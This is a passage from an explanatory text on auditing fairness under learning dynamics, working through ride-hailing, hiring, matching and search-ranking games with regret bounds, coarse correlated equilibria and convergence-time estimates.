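An auditor who collects data while both drivers work the busy zone finds a gap of 2 rides (4 against 2) and 5 riders in the quiet zone who never get a car.

This can't last if the drivers learn. B would get 5 rides instead of 2 by moving to the quiet zone, and once B has moved, neither driver gains by switching. But A would also gain by moving, getting 5 rides instead of 4, and if A moves first, B will stay. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria that serve all 11 riders, but the gap is +1 in one and −1 in the other.

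In a third Nash equilibrium, A goes to the busy zone 59 percent of the time and B 73 percent, each choosing independently. The average gap is 0.91, and on 54 percent of evenings one of the zones has no driver.

### Finding the smallest and largest gap

An auditor who doesn't know which equilibrium will emerge can compute the range of average gaps across all coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs). Both ends of the range can be found by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Hartline points out that linear programs also easily find correlated equilibria, a stricter type of CCE, in games where Nash equilibria are intractable to compute.

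The unknowns are the shares of evenings on which each joint choice occurs:

- w: both drivers in the busy zone
- x: A busy, B quiet
- y: A quiet, B busy
- z: both in the quiet zone

The average gap is 2w + x − y + (5/3)z. Each driver must have nothing to gain from always choosing one zone, which gives four constraints:

- A, always busy: (8/3)z − y ≤ 0
- A, always quiet: w − (8/3)x ≤ 0
- B, always busy: (13/3)z − 3x ≤ 0
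- B, always quiet: 3w − (13/3)y ≤ 0

The last one, for example, covers the case where B always goes to the quiet zone. B would gain 3 rides on evenings when both drivers are now in the busy zone (5 instead of 2) and lose 13/3 on evenings when B now has the busy zone alone (5/3 instead of 6).

A computer would normally solve this, but here it can be done by hand. The shares add up to 1, so x = 1 − w − y − z, and the average gap becomes

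1 + w − 2y + (2/3)z

B's "always quiet" constraint gives w ≤ (13/9)y, and A's "always busy" constraint gives z ≤ (3/8)y. With these bounds, the gap is at most 1 − (11/36)y, which is never more than 1. No joint choice has a gap below −1. The two equilibria in which the drivers work separate zones reach these limits, one with a gap of 1 and the other with a gap of −1.

The range is therefore −1 to +1. The audited gap of 2 lies outside it, so the auditor can say that the gap will shrink if the drivers learn, but not which driver will be better off.

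Real learners always have some regret left. If each driver's average regret is at most e, each zero in the constraints becomes e, which gives w ≤ e/3 + (13/9)y and z ≤ (3/8)(y + e), and the upper end of the range becomes

1 + e/3 + e/4 = 1 + 7e/12

when e is small. The lower end stays at −1. If each driver's regret is at most 0.12 rides per evening, the gap is at most 1.07. An average gap of 2 would need both drivers in the busy zone every evening, and B's regret would then be 3.

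Requiring drivers to have no swap regret, a stricter standard than no regret, doesn't narrow the range of fairness results. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a learner with only two actions and no regret also has no swap regret. Drivers in this game have two actions, so every CCE already meets the stricter standard.

Suppose the platform reacts to the static audit by splitting shared requests equally. The audited gap falls from 2 to 0, so the platform passes. But the range of possible gaps after the drivers adapt is still −1 to +1, because two drivers in separate zones never share requests.

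The method needs a fairness measure that is linear in the shares. A ratio of average earnings isn't linear, but an auditor can still test whether B earns at least 80 percent as much as A, because that condition can be written as "B's average − 0.8 × A's average ≥ 0", which is linear. Every CCE of this game passes that test, although in the static audit B earned only 50 percent as much as A.

Size is a harder problem. With two zones, 20 drivers have about a million joint choices and 40 drivers have about a trillion. If drivers in the same group are interchangeable, the auditor only needs to track how many from each group are in each zone. For two groups of 20, that leaves 21 × 21 = 441 unknowns, which are easy to solve for.

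### Equal on average, unequal every evening

A and B could take turns in the busy zone, like the two couriers earlier. Each would average 5.5 rides with no regret, and the gap between their averages would be zero, but every evening one driver would get one more ride than the other.

This is true of the game as a whole, because none of the four joint choices gives the drivers equal numbers. The gap can average zero across evenings even though it is never zero on any one evening. An auditor who cares about single evenings can average the absolute gap instead. This measure is also linear, and it ranges from 1 to about 1.5 across the CCEs.

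Whether this matters depends on how long a turn lasts. Drivers who swap every evening will hardly notice. If A has the busy zone from January to June and B has it from July to December, the average gap over the year is still zero, but a quarterly audit would find a gap of +1 or −1, and B can't pay the rent in March with money B won't earn until the autumn.

The auditor also needs records that show where both drivers worked on each evening, because each driver's own timetable can look the same under equilibria with different gaps. Suppose A works the busy zone on 13 evenings out of 22 and B on 16. If they choose independently, this is the third Nash equilibrium, and the gap is 0.91. If they coordinate so that they are never both in the quiet zone, this is a different CCE, and the gap is 0.5.

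*The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) studies an extreme case, in which travellers use multiplicative weights to choose between two roads and equilibrium traffic is perfectly efficient. Once demand is high enough, their choices stop settling and can become chaotic. The traffic on each road, averaged over time, still matches the equilibrium, but with large populations the average travel time approaches the worst possible value for almost every starting point. An auditor who applied a fairness formula to the average traffic would be assessing conditions that never occur on any day.

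### Which equilibrium do people reach?

An auditor who knew more about how people learn could narrow the range of possible fairness results. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to consider the whole range, because for every CCE there are regret-minimising algorithms that reach it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) describe such algorithms in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*. Each agent follows a fixed schedule of actions that produces the desired CCE, and switches to an ordinary learning algorithm if the other agent departs from the schedule.

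Few drivers would do anything so elaborate. Kolumbus and Nisan show that more natural algorithms, which rarely choose actions with a poor record, can converge only to a subset of CCEs. For instance, if two such algorithms bid against each other in a first-price auction and play converges, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays about the other bidder's value. Other CCEs of the same auction have much lower prices.

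*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under Hedge and related learning algorithms, a Nash equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby play only if it is strict, meaning that each player has a unique best response. In the two-driver game, this rules out the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise and leaves the two with gaps of +1 and −1. The auditor then has far fewer outcomes to consider but still doesn't know whether the gap will be positive or negative.

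The sign of the gap can depend on details such as the drivers' starting choices and learning speeds. Suppose both drivers use Hedge with a very low learning rate and begin by choosing each zone half the time. Both shift towards the busy zone at first, A a little faster, and then B moves to the quiet zone. The gap settles at +1. If A had begun by choosing the busy zone 40 percent of the time, B would have ended up with the busy zone and the gap would be −1. The same happens if both begin at 50 percent but B learns four times as fast as A.

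*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) examines learning speed in larger networks by simulating 200 commuters, half from each of two origins, who learn their routes by trial and error over 10,000 rounds. In a simple network where equilibrium theory predicts no gap between the origins, the gap oscillates around zero when everyone learns at the same speed. When one group learns faster, it gains an advantage in travel time and keeps it to the end.

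They also modelled the Amsterdam metro. In equilibrium, opening the North–South line roughly halves the extra travel cost for commuters from the west compared with those from the east, from 27 to 13.75. However, when the eastern commuters learned faster, the western ones settled at longer travel times than in equilibrium. The commuters use Q-learning, which doesn't guarantee low regret, so they may not reach a CCE. The learning speeds are also assumptions, based on evidence that richer people explore more.

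Learners who react too strongly can also end up outside the range. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies two agents choosing between two identical resources. With a very high, fixed learning rate, Hedge, which multiplies each probability by (1 − ε)^cost, falls into a two-step cycle from infinitely many starting points. Roughly, both agents leave the crowded resource at the same time and crowd the other one. A nearly identical rule, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost, converges to a Nash equilibrium.

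If A and B jumped back and forth together like this, the average gap would be 1.83, close to the static audit's result. Their regrets would be 1.33 and 2.17 rides per evening, so they wouldn't be no-regret learners. An auditor who sees a gap outside the predicted range therefore has some evidence that the learning model is wrong, or that learning hasn't finished.

A platform that supplies the drivers' software could choose which equilibrium they reach. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, designed a learning rule that leads identical players to the one equilibrium where they all behave alike. The rule penalises each player for departing from the group's average behaviour, which the player estimates from how crowded their own choices are. It works from any starting point, provided everyone uses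 it.

The rule applies to the two-driver game if the drivers split shared requests equally. Each then goes to the busy zone 64 percent of the time, and the expected gap is zero. But they choose the same zone on more than half of evenings and average 4.1 rides each. Taking turns in the busy zone would also make the average gap zero, with 5.5 rides each.

### Unequal wages for identical candidates

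The dispatch rule favoured A, but unequal equilibria can also arise without any unfairness in the rules. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2025) shows this in a model of a hiring market where all candidates are equally skilled, all firms are alike, and nobody starts with more bargaining power.

A firm and a candidate meet and bargain over the value the hire would create, which the model sets at 1. A coin toss decides who makes the first offer. If the other side rejects it, either party can walk away at a cost τ and find someone else. Otherwise they swap roles and try again, but the delay multiplies the value by δ, a number below 1. Kamp and Fish look for strategies that remain best responses at every point in the bargaining, so that nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out.

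Many divisions of the value pass this test. Suppose there are two types of candidate, who differ only in the strategies they play, and a firm meets each type with probability p and 1 − p. The largest possible gap between the two types' shares is

(δ − τ) / (1 − τp)

where p is the share of the better-paid type. With δ = 0.9, τ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this is 0.84. One type gets about 90 percent of the value and the other about 6 percent. An equal split is also an equilibrium with exactly the same numbers.

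The low-paid candidates accept because they expect nothing better if they refuse, and everyone else's strategy makes that expectation correct. Kamp and Fish compare this to social norms under which women negotiate less than men. They warn that a regulator who equalised the split once might see the gap return, because the expectations behind it would remain.

They then ask whether an algorithm could learn such an outcome. Their learners, from the same family as Hedge, bargain repeatedly in a simpler game with two players and one or two rounds of offers. In one example, a firm starts by offering half the value to each of two equally good candidates. If offers come in steps of 5 percent, a candidate who starts out willing to accept 5 percent ends up with 5 percent, and one who starts out demanding 95 percent ends up with 95 percent, given suitable plans for the second round.

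Kamp and Fish prove the no-regret guarantee for one version of the algorithm and convergence to unequal outcomes for another. This mismatch is the lesser limitation, because play in the second version stays at a Nash equilibrium once it gets there, so average regret in those runs also tends to zero. The more serious limitation is that the results show only that unequal outcomes are possible. Outcomes differ between *groups* only if their members start from systematically different positions, and the model doesn't specify how often they would.

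This means an auditor has to look at the wages, because checking candidates' qualifications and the fairness of the rules can't rule out an unequal result.

### When the platform learns too

The discussion so far assumes that the platform keeps its rule while participants adapt. Real platforms retrain their models on new data, which reflect how people responded to the old model.

In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019) model an institution that picks the most profitable rule for the current population. People then decide whether to become qualified under that rule, and the institution chooses again. This process can have several equilibria.

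In a simple example, an employer gains 1 from hiring a qualified person and loses 1 from hiring an unqualified one. It can use a test that 80 percent of qualified people and 20 percent of unqualified people pass. The employer does best to hire nobody if fewer than 20 percent of applicants are qualified, to use the test if between 20 and 80 percent are, and to hire everybody if more than 80 percent are. If a job is worth 1 and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 60 percent of people will qualify when there is a test, by the same arithmetic as in the Penn and Patty example, and nobody will qualify when there is no test.

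Now suppose two groups of equal size have the same costs, but 50 percent of one is qualified today and only 10 percent of the other. If the employer sets a separate rule for each, it tests the first group, whose qualified share rises to 60 percent, and stops hiring from the second, whose share falls to zero. If it uses one rule for both, 30 percent of all applicants are qualified, so it tests everyone and both groups reach 60 percent. Liu and colleagues prove in their general model that separate rules can trap an initially disadvantaged group in this way. They also find that subsidising the cost of becoming qualified improves that group's equilibrium.

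Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable forecast when predictions change the outcomes they predict, a problem studied in *performative prediction*. Suppose 12 riders in an outlying district would get no car if the platform published no forecast, and each unserved request it forecasts draws in one extra driver. A forecast of 12 brings 12 drivers, and nobody goes unserved. The platform retrains on that day's data and forecasts zero, so no extra drivers come and 12 riders go unserved. An audit comparing this district with the city centre would get opposite results on alternate days.

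The stable forecast is 6, which brings 6 drivers and leaves 6 riders unserved. The platform can get there by moving only part of the way towards each day's result. If each forecast request draws in λ drivers and the platform corrects a fraction s of its error each time, the forecast settles only if

s < 2 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, correcting half the error works. With λ = 3, it produces another endless cycle.

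*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves a similar pattern for several models that learn from data they jointly influence. If their learning rates are low enough, the models converge to a stable point, where each is the best model for the data they all produce. But for any fixed learning rate, a strong enough combined influence can make the process chaotic, so that tiny initial differences make later results unpredictable. This can happen even with a single model. An equilibrium evaluation of a chaotic system would describe a state the system never settles into.

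A platform could also exploit participants by using what it knows about how they learn. Deng and colleagues compare what it can earn against a learner with its *Stackelberg value*, the most it could earn by announcing a fixed policy, possibly a random one, and letting the other side respond as well as possible. They give an example in which a platform can earn more than this value. In the version below, which has rounder numbers, the platform has two policies and the driver has three options. Each cell gives the platform's payoff and then the driver's.

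| | Option L | Option M | Option R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value here is 0. Suppose the platform uses policy 1 for 500 rounds and then policy 2 for 500, and the driver always picks the option with the best total so far. The driver chooses L in the first half and accumulates 50. After the switch, L loses 1 per round, so the driver moves to R within 50 rounds. Option M now gains 1 per round, but it lost 500 in the first half and catches up only at the end. The platform collects 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over all 1,000 rounds, and the driver earns nothing overall.

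The driver has no regret, because no single option would have earned more than zero over all 1,000 rounds. But playing M every time they had played R would have earned 450. Deng and colleagues prove that this kind of exploitation can't work against a learner with no swap regret, so it can't work against a no-regret learner with only two options. If one group of drivers uses better software than another, a platform could exploit only the group with the weaker software, and both groups would still pass a test for low regret.

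### What the auditor has to hold fixed

To evaluate fairness at equilibrium, the auditor therefore has to fix the game by specifying who takes part, what they can choose, what they want, how much demand there is and how the platform divides it. If the platform retrains, the auditor also has to specify its updating rule and the size of its corrections, and check that the process settles. The result also depends on the period over which the auditor averages. To get a single number instead of a range, the auditor may need to know how participants learn, how fast, and where they start.

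Some of these are hard to determine, and small changes can have large effects. In the table, only the number of requests in the two-driver game's busy zone changes.

| Requests in busy zone | Static gap, both drivers there | Gap after no-regret learning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | anywhere from −1 to +1 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 18 | 6 | 6 |

With 9 requests, A does better in the busy zone whatever B does, so B moves to the quiet zone. This is the only equilibrium, and adaptation widens the gap. With 18 requests, the static audit is exactly right, because B gains more from a third of the busy zone's requests than from all of the quiet zone's.

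## How many rounds learning needs, and how long that takes

An auditor who can compute where behaviour will settle also needs to know how long settling will take. If drivers take ten years to settle, a static audit may be accurate for most of the time that people are subject to the rule. Learning theory measures this delay in rounds, and the calendar time depends on how often people revise their behaviour.

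### From regret to calendar time

Hartline gives an upper bound on regret for Hedge, the learning method that shifts probability towards actions with a good record. With k actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, expected regret per round after T rounds is at most

2 × √(ln k / T)

If nobody's regret exceeds r, the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) to within r. Setting the bound equal to r gives the number of rounds that guarantees this:

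T = 4 × ln k / r²

With two actions and a tolerance of 0.1, a tenth of the payoff range, T is 4 × 0.693 / 0.01, or about 277 rounds. That is about nine months if people revise their choices daily, and more than five years if they revise weekly. Software that changes prices every ten minutes would complete 277 rounds in two days.

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of rounds. The tolerance applies to payoffs, so an auditor has to work out separately how it affects the fairness gap. In the two-driver game, where a driver can serve up to 6 requests, a tolerance of 0.1 is 0.6 rides per evening, which allows an average gap of up to 1.35 rides instead of 1. Reducing regret to 0.12 rides limits the average gap to 1.07 rides, but takes about 6,900 evenings, or 19 years, by this bound.

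These figures are guarantees for the worst case, and real adjustment may be much faster. A tighter textbook bound, √(ln k / 2T), uses a higher learning rate and cuts the 277 rounds to 35. Most people also face easier problems than the worst case. Suppose one district always pays a courier 0.5 more than the other. With a learning rate of 0.05, the one behind the 277-round guarantee, her average regret falls to 0.1 after 137 evenings. With a learning rate of 1, it takes 11 evenings, and by then she chooses the better district 97 percent of the time. But at that rate she has no useful guarantee if the payoffs change to her disadvantage.

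An auditor therefore can't treat nine months as a forecast, or assume that behaviour is still unsettled after two.

### Faster learning when everyone learns

Hedge's guarantee covers any sequence of payoffs, even one that an adversary chooses. Other drivers are learning too, and they usually aren't adversaries. If they change their habits gradually, tonight's payoffs will resemble last night's.

*Optimistic Hedge* uses this by counting the latest payoff twice, the second time as a forecast of the next one. In the three-evening example, the north had a payoff of 1 twice, and the south had a payoff of 1 on the last evening. Ordinary Hedge with a learning rate of 1 would choose the north on the fourth evening with probability 2/3. Optimistic Hedge counts the south's latest payoff again, which makes the totals equal, so it chooses the north with probability 1/2.

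Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, showed why this helps in games with any number of participants. They bound a participant's total regret by an expression of the form

α + β × (sum of squared changes in her payoffs) − γ × (sum of squared changes in her strategy)

In a fixed game, a participant's payoffs change only when others change their strategies. Each participant's strategy changes therefore raise the bounds on the others' regret, while lowering the bound on her own. If everyone learns slowly enough, these effects cancel when the bounds are added up, and total regret stays below a constant however long play lasts.

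The sum of everyone's regret can be small even when one person's regret is large, because regret is negative for anyone who does better than every fixed action. Syrgkanis and colleagues proved that each individual's regret per round falls in proportion to 1/T^(3/4), compared with 1/T^(1/2) for Hedge. In *Hedging in games*, Chen and Peng (2020) improved the rate to 1/T^(5/6) for two players. They also proved that ordinary Hedge can't beat 1/T^(1/2) in general, even when both players use it.

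*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) brought the rate close to 1/T for any number of participants by analysing Optimistic Hedge more closely, without changing the algorithm. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) changed the algorithm so that a participant learns more slowly when her regret becomes very negative. Total regret then grows only with the logarithm of T. *Cautious Optimism* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the idea to participants who use different learning rules from a broad family.

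In 2026 several groups removed the dependence on T altogether, so that each participant's total regret stays below a fixed number forever. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026) did this with forecasts that draw on many past rounds. The first paper's bound grows with the 21st power of the number of participants, so doubling that number multiplies the bound by about two million. The second paper's bound grows with the cube. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, needed only the latest round for their forecast and proved a bound of

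96 × √n × (2 + ln k)

for n participants with up to k actions each. Doubling the number of participants raises this by 41 percent.

Plain Optimistic Hedge has a weaker guarantee. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proves that it too can keep total regret below a fixed number, but the proof doesn't show how large that number is. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) then shows that its size depends on the number of players. With two players and a low enough fixed learning rate, the bound is proportional to k × ln k. With three or more, one player's regret is exponential in the number of actions in some games. Unless the learning rate is tiny, that player's regret can grow in proportion to time, so she never becomes a no-regret learner. In the game the paper constructs, two players follow a four-round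 cycle, and the third keeps expecting the next round to resemble the last.

*Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the learning rate adapt, and gives a bound of 5,120 × √n × ln k.

### Why a faster rate may not help an audit

If total regret never exceeds a constant C, average regret per round after T rounds is at most C/T, so halving the tolerance only doubles the number of rounds needed. This rate is valuable for computing an equilibrium very precisely, but an auditor needs much less precision, and at that level the size of C matters more than the rate.

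For two participants with two actions each, Soleymani and Piliouras's bound is 96 × 1.414 × 2.693, or about 366. Nobody can lose more than 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative for the first 365 rounds. It equals the Hedge bound when

366 / T = 2 × √(0.693 / T)

which gives T ≈ 48,000, or 132 years of daily play. By then both bounds are below 0.008 per round, far below the tolerance of 0.1. Against the tighter version of the Hedge bound, the new one pulls ahead only after about 386,000 rounds.

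The next table gives the rounds that each bound needs to guarantee a regret of 0.1 when everyone has two actions.

| Method | Bound on total regret | 2 participants | 20 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 2√(T ln k) | 277 | 277 |
| Optimistic Hedge (2015 bound) | (4 + ln k) × √(n − 1) × T^(1/4) | 169 | 1,205 |
| Soleymani and Piliouras's method (2026) | 96√n × (2 + ln k) | about 3,700 | about 11,600 |
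| Ha and Luo's method (2026) | 5,120√n × ln k | about 50,200 | about 158,700 |

The newest bounds require the most rounds. The tighter Hedge bound requires the fewest, at 35. Of the others, only the 2015 bound requires fewer than 277, and only in the smaller game. The table compares proven bounds, and the algorithms may learn far faster than these guarantee. The 2021 result of Daskalakis and colleagues is even harder to use at this scale. According to Soleymani and colleagues, it has extremely large hidden constants and holds only once T exceeds a constant times n × (ln T)⁴.

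The faster rates also require every participant to use a suitable algorithm, a condition few markets meet. If the others behave arbitrarily, a safeguarded version of Soleymani and Piliouras's method still limits total regret, but only to about 366 + 34√T over T rounds with two participants and two actions. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 per round then takes roughly 126,000 rounds.

Participants must also observe the exact expected payoff of every action, averaged over what the others might have done. A driver sees only what actually happened on one evening. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, show the difference with two players who choose between two bins and incur a cost when they choose the same one. If both start by choosing at random, the expected costs of the two bins are equal, so learners who see expected costs keep choosing at random and have no regret.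 But their actual choices still coincide on some rounds and not on others. This random variation adds an amount of order 1/√T to regret per round measured on actual costs, which cancels the gain from the faster method.

Foster and colleagues recover fast learning by comparing a participant's cost with an easier target, the cost of the best fixed action scaled up slightly. By this standard, even ordinary Hedge does well quickly using only actual outcomes, and in many games the participants' total cost soon comes close to the level that equilibrium theory guarantees. This is less useful to a fairness auditor, because the total cost can settle before its division between groups does. If costs are high, even a slight scaling also allows considerable regret.

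### Limited feedback, turnover and changing rules

The 277-round figure assumes that a driver learns each evening what every zone would have paid. If she sees only her own result, known as *bandit feedback*, she needs more rounds. Hartline cites a bound by Auer and co-authors (2002) for this case:

2.63 × √(k × ln k / T)

The extra factor of k makes learning much harder when there are many options. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach a regret of 0.1, and how long that takes for someone who revises daily.

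| Actions | Sees every payoff | Sees only her own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 277 (9 months) | 959 (2.6 years) |
| 10 | 921 (2.5 years) | about 15,900 (44 years) |
| 100 | 1,842 (5 years) | about 318,500 (870 years) |

A driver who sees every payoff learns about all 100 zones each evening, so learning about 100 zones takes her less than seven times as long as learning about two. But a driver who sees only her own earnings learns about one zone per evening. Real drivers can do better than the figures in the last column because they can compare notes and assume that neighbouring zones are similar, which the bound does not account for. An auditor who wants to estimate adaptation time should therefore find out which payoffs participants can see. A platform that publishes a map of recent earnings may speed up adaptation considerably.

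Turnover interrupts learning. Suppose 1 percent of drivers leave every day and newcomers replace them. The average driver stays 100 days, and only about 6 percent stay for 277 days. A newcomer who starts from scratch and sees every payoff is guaranteed a regret of at most 0.17 after 100 days. Newcomers may also want different things from the drivers they replace, which would change the payoffs of everyone who stays.

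Foster and colleagues model turnover by replacing each participant with some probability in every round. They show that total welfare can stay close to the guaranteed level under considerable turnover if participants use learning methods that adapt to change, such as a noisy version of Hedge. But if experienced drivers earn more and one group leaves sooner, a fairness gap can persist even when everyone learns equally well.

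Changes to the rules have a similar effect. A driver who has learned where to wait under one dispatch rule may have to start again under the next. If a platform revises its rule every 90 days, a driver who has two options and revises daily is guaranteed a regret of at most 0.18 by the time each rule ends. Averaging over a whole year doesn't solve this, because the best fixed choice for the year may be poor under every individual rule.

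Foster and colleagues allow for change by comparing a participant with a sequence of best actions instead of a single one. If the sequence switches K times, the fixed part of their bound is multiplied by 1 + K. With four switches, a participant needs about five times as many rounds to bring the per-round average of that part down to the same level.

The auditor needs to compare how long adaptation takes with how long the rule will stay in place. If the rule will change before behaviour settles, an equilibrium evaluation describes conditions that nobody will experience. Repeated static audits would then be more informative, because they measure the gap while behaviour is still adjusting.

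### Why Nash equilibrium may stay out of reach

Learners can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) more easily than a Nash equilibrium, because they can get there by each independently keeping their own regret low. In some games, they would not reach a Nash equilibrium even with unlimited time.

A Nash equilibrium also requires players to choose independently, and averaging play over time can make their choices correlated. When the two couriers alternate between districts, each evening's play is a Nash equilibrium, but play averaged over all evenings is only a CCE, because one courier's location always reveals the other's.

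Limited knowledge, like computational hardness, is an obstacle to finding a Nash equilibrium. Learning is *uncoupled* when people adjust without using information about each other's payoffs. Most drivers learn this way, since they know their own earnings and costs but not those of the people they compete with. Soleymani and colleagues cite proofs by Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) and Milionis and co-authors (2023) that no uncoupled learning process converges to Nash equilibrium in every game.

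These results apply to games in general, and many particular games are easier. For example, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium. An auditor who measures fairness at a Nash equilibrium therefore needs a market-specific reason to expect people to reach it. An auditor who computes the range of fairness across all CCEs only needs to expect people's regret to become low.

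### When stability, low regret and fairness can coexist

In the earlier examples, people choose an action and the platform divides the results. In a matching market, the platform pairs people up, and they may find out whether they like a match only after it is made. Cen and Shah (2022), in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners*, ask whether such a platform can treat everyone well while people are still learning which matches they like.

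In their model, users and providers don't know at first how much they will value each partner. After every match, each side gets a noisy estimate of that value. Everyone then reports a score for each partner, which is their average experience with that partner plus a bonus if they have rarely tried them. The platform uses these scores to find a *stable* matching, in which no user and provider would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. It does this with the Gale–Shapley algorithm, in which one side proposes and the other keeps the best offer so far.

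Regret has a different meaning here. It is the difference between what a person gets and what she would get in her best stable matching, where stability depends on people's true preferences. Cen and Shah call regret low if it grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, and they call a system unfair if some people have low regret and others don't.

Several matchings can be stable, and applicants and employers may prefer different ones. Suppose Ana prefers the clinic and Ben prefers the school, but the clinic prefers Ben and the school prefers Ana. Each applicant values the preferred job at 3 and the other at 1. Each employer values its preferred applicant at 2 and the other at 1. The platform could give both applicants their first choice, or both employers theirs, and either matching would be stable. If employers propose, they get their first choice, and Ana and Ben each receive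 1 instead of 3. Each applicant's regret then grows by 2 every round, indefinitely, while the employers have low regret.

Building on earlier work by Liu and co-authors, Cen and Shah prove that without costs or payments, a platform can't guarantee stability together with fairness or low regret for all. They note that a platform could use this result to excuse poor outcomes for some users, but they also show that the conflict can disappear when participants exchange money or effort.

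One solution is a *balanced transfer*, in which whoever values a match more compensates the other until both gain equally. If Ana works at the clinic, she values the match at 3 and the clinic values it at 1, so she transfers 1 to the clinic and both get 2. If she works at the school, the school transfers to her and both get 1.5. With these transfers, everyone prefers the matching that gives the applicants their first choice, and it is the only stable one. Cen and Shah prove that balanced transfers always give stability, low regret, fairness and at least half of the maximum total welfare.

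Whether payments resolve the conflict depends on their form. If everyone pays the same fixed percentage, below 100%, of what they think a match is worth, their rankings don't change and the conflict remains. At 100%, nobody gains by leaving, so every matching is stable and the platform can choose whichever it prefers. Setting one price for each provider, the same for all users, can work if there is a limit to how much users value any provider. Cen and Shah prove that some such pricing rule gives stability, low regret and fairness, though not necessarily high welfare. The payments must also let people learn which partners they like, which a badly designed fee can prevent.

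These results depend on a central platform, a fixed set of participants with fixed preferences, and honest reports. Their definition of fairness compares only how fast people's regret grows, so it can miss a fairness gap. Two groups can both have low regret while one earns half as much because its best stable matches are worth half as much.

Learning can again be slow. In the example with Ana and Ben, suppose the noise in each experience has a standard deviation of 1 and the bonus parameter, which must exceed 2, is 3. Under balanced transfers, the theorem then limits each person's regret to about 1,540 × ln T. This limit falls to 0.2 per round, a tenth of what each of them earns, after roughly 88,000 matches per person.

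## Simulated platforms: what happens when providers learn

Worst-case bounds give little information about how long learning takes on a particular platform, or who gains from it. Researchers can study both by simulating providers that learn and compete. Most of these simulations model search engines, video sites or markets for services, where providers change what they offer to win more attention or jobs.

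### Publishers competing for search traffic

Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, model websites that rewrite their pages to rank higher. Each page is a point in a space with k dimensions, and so is each thing that users search for. A page is more relevant to a search the closer it lies to it. Every publisher has a page it would prefer to offer, and its payoff is

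share of users who see its page − λ × distance from its preferred page

where λ is how much it dislikes changing the page. The platform gives publisher i the share

g(dᵢ) / Σⱼ g(dⱼ)

where dᵢ is the distance from its page to the search and g is a decreasing function called the activation function. If two pages lie at distances of 0.2 and 0.5, g(d) = 1 − d gives them 62 and 38 percent of users, and g(d) = √(1 − d) gives them 56 and 44 percent.

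Madmon and colleagues' main result is that if g is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, the publishers' average pages converge to a Nash equilibrium under any no-regret learning method. Both functions above are concave. The proof uses a theorem by Even-Dar and co-authors (2009), which needs two properties:

- The sum of all payoffs is concave in the publishers' pages. This is true of any ranking rule here, because the shares always add up to 1.
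- Each publisher's payoff is convex in the other publishers' pages. This is where g has to be concave.

Convexity means that any fixed page earns a publisher no more against its rivals' average pages than it would have earned, on average, against their actual pages. A fixed page therefore can't earn more against the average pages than the publisher's actual average payoff plus its average regret. Concavity means that the publishers' total payoff at the average pages is at least as high as the average of their total payoffs over time. Together these imply that no publisher can gain more by switching from its average page than the sum of all publishers' average regrets. With three publishers and an average regret of 0.01 each, that limit is 0.03.

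This is much better for an auditor than the two-driver game, where the gap could settle anywhere from −1 to +1. If the model uses squared distances, it has only one equilibrium. The same argument also implies that each publisher's average share of traffic converges to its share at that equilibrium, so the auditor gets a single exposure gap.

For example, suppose pages lie on a line from 0 to 1 and every user searches for the point 0. Publisher A's preferred page is at 0.4 and B's is at 0.8, distances are squared, and λ is 0.5.

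| | g(d) = 1 − d | g(d) = √(1 − d) |
|---|---|---|
| A's share minus B's, before adaptation | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| A's share minus B's, at equilibrium | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Average relevance to users, at equilibrium | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Publishers' total payoff, at equilibrium | 0.94 | 0.97 |

In a static audit, the square-root rule roughly halves the gap. Once the publishers have adapted, the two rules are almost equally fair, but the square-root rule is worse for users. B does most of the adapting. Under the first rule, B moves its page from 0.8 to 0.49, while A moves its page from 0.4 to 0.26. If the auditor subtracts what these changes cost the publishers, the gap at equilibrium is 0.14 instead of 0.10.

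Madmon and colleagues found the same trade-off between users and publishers on a larger scale in simulations, though they didn't compare groups of publishers. They ran 500 simulations for each setting, with random pages and searches, and counted the rounds until no publisher could gain more than 0.0001 by moving away from the average pages. Rules that shared traffic more equally left publishers better off and users worse off, because publishers had less reason to write what users were looking for. Simulations with these rules also took longer to settle.

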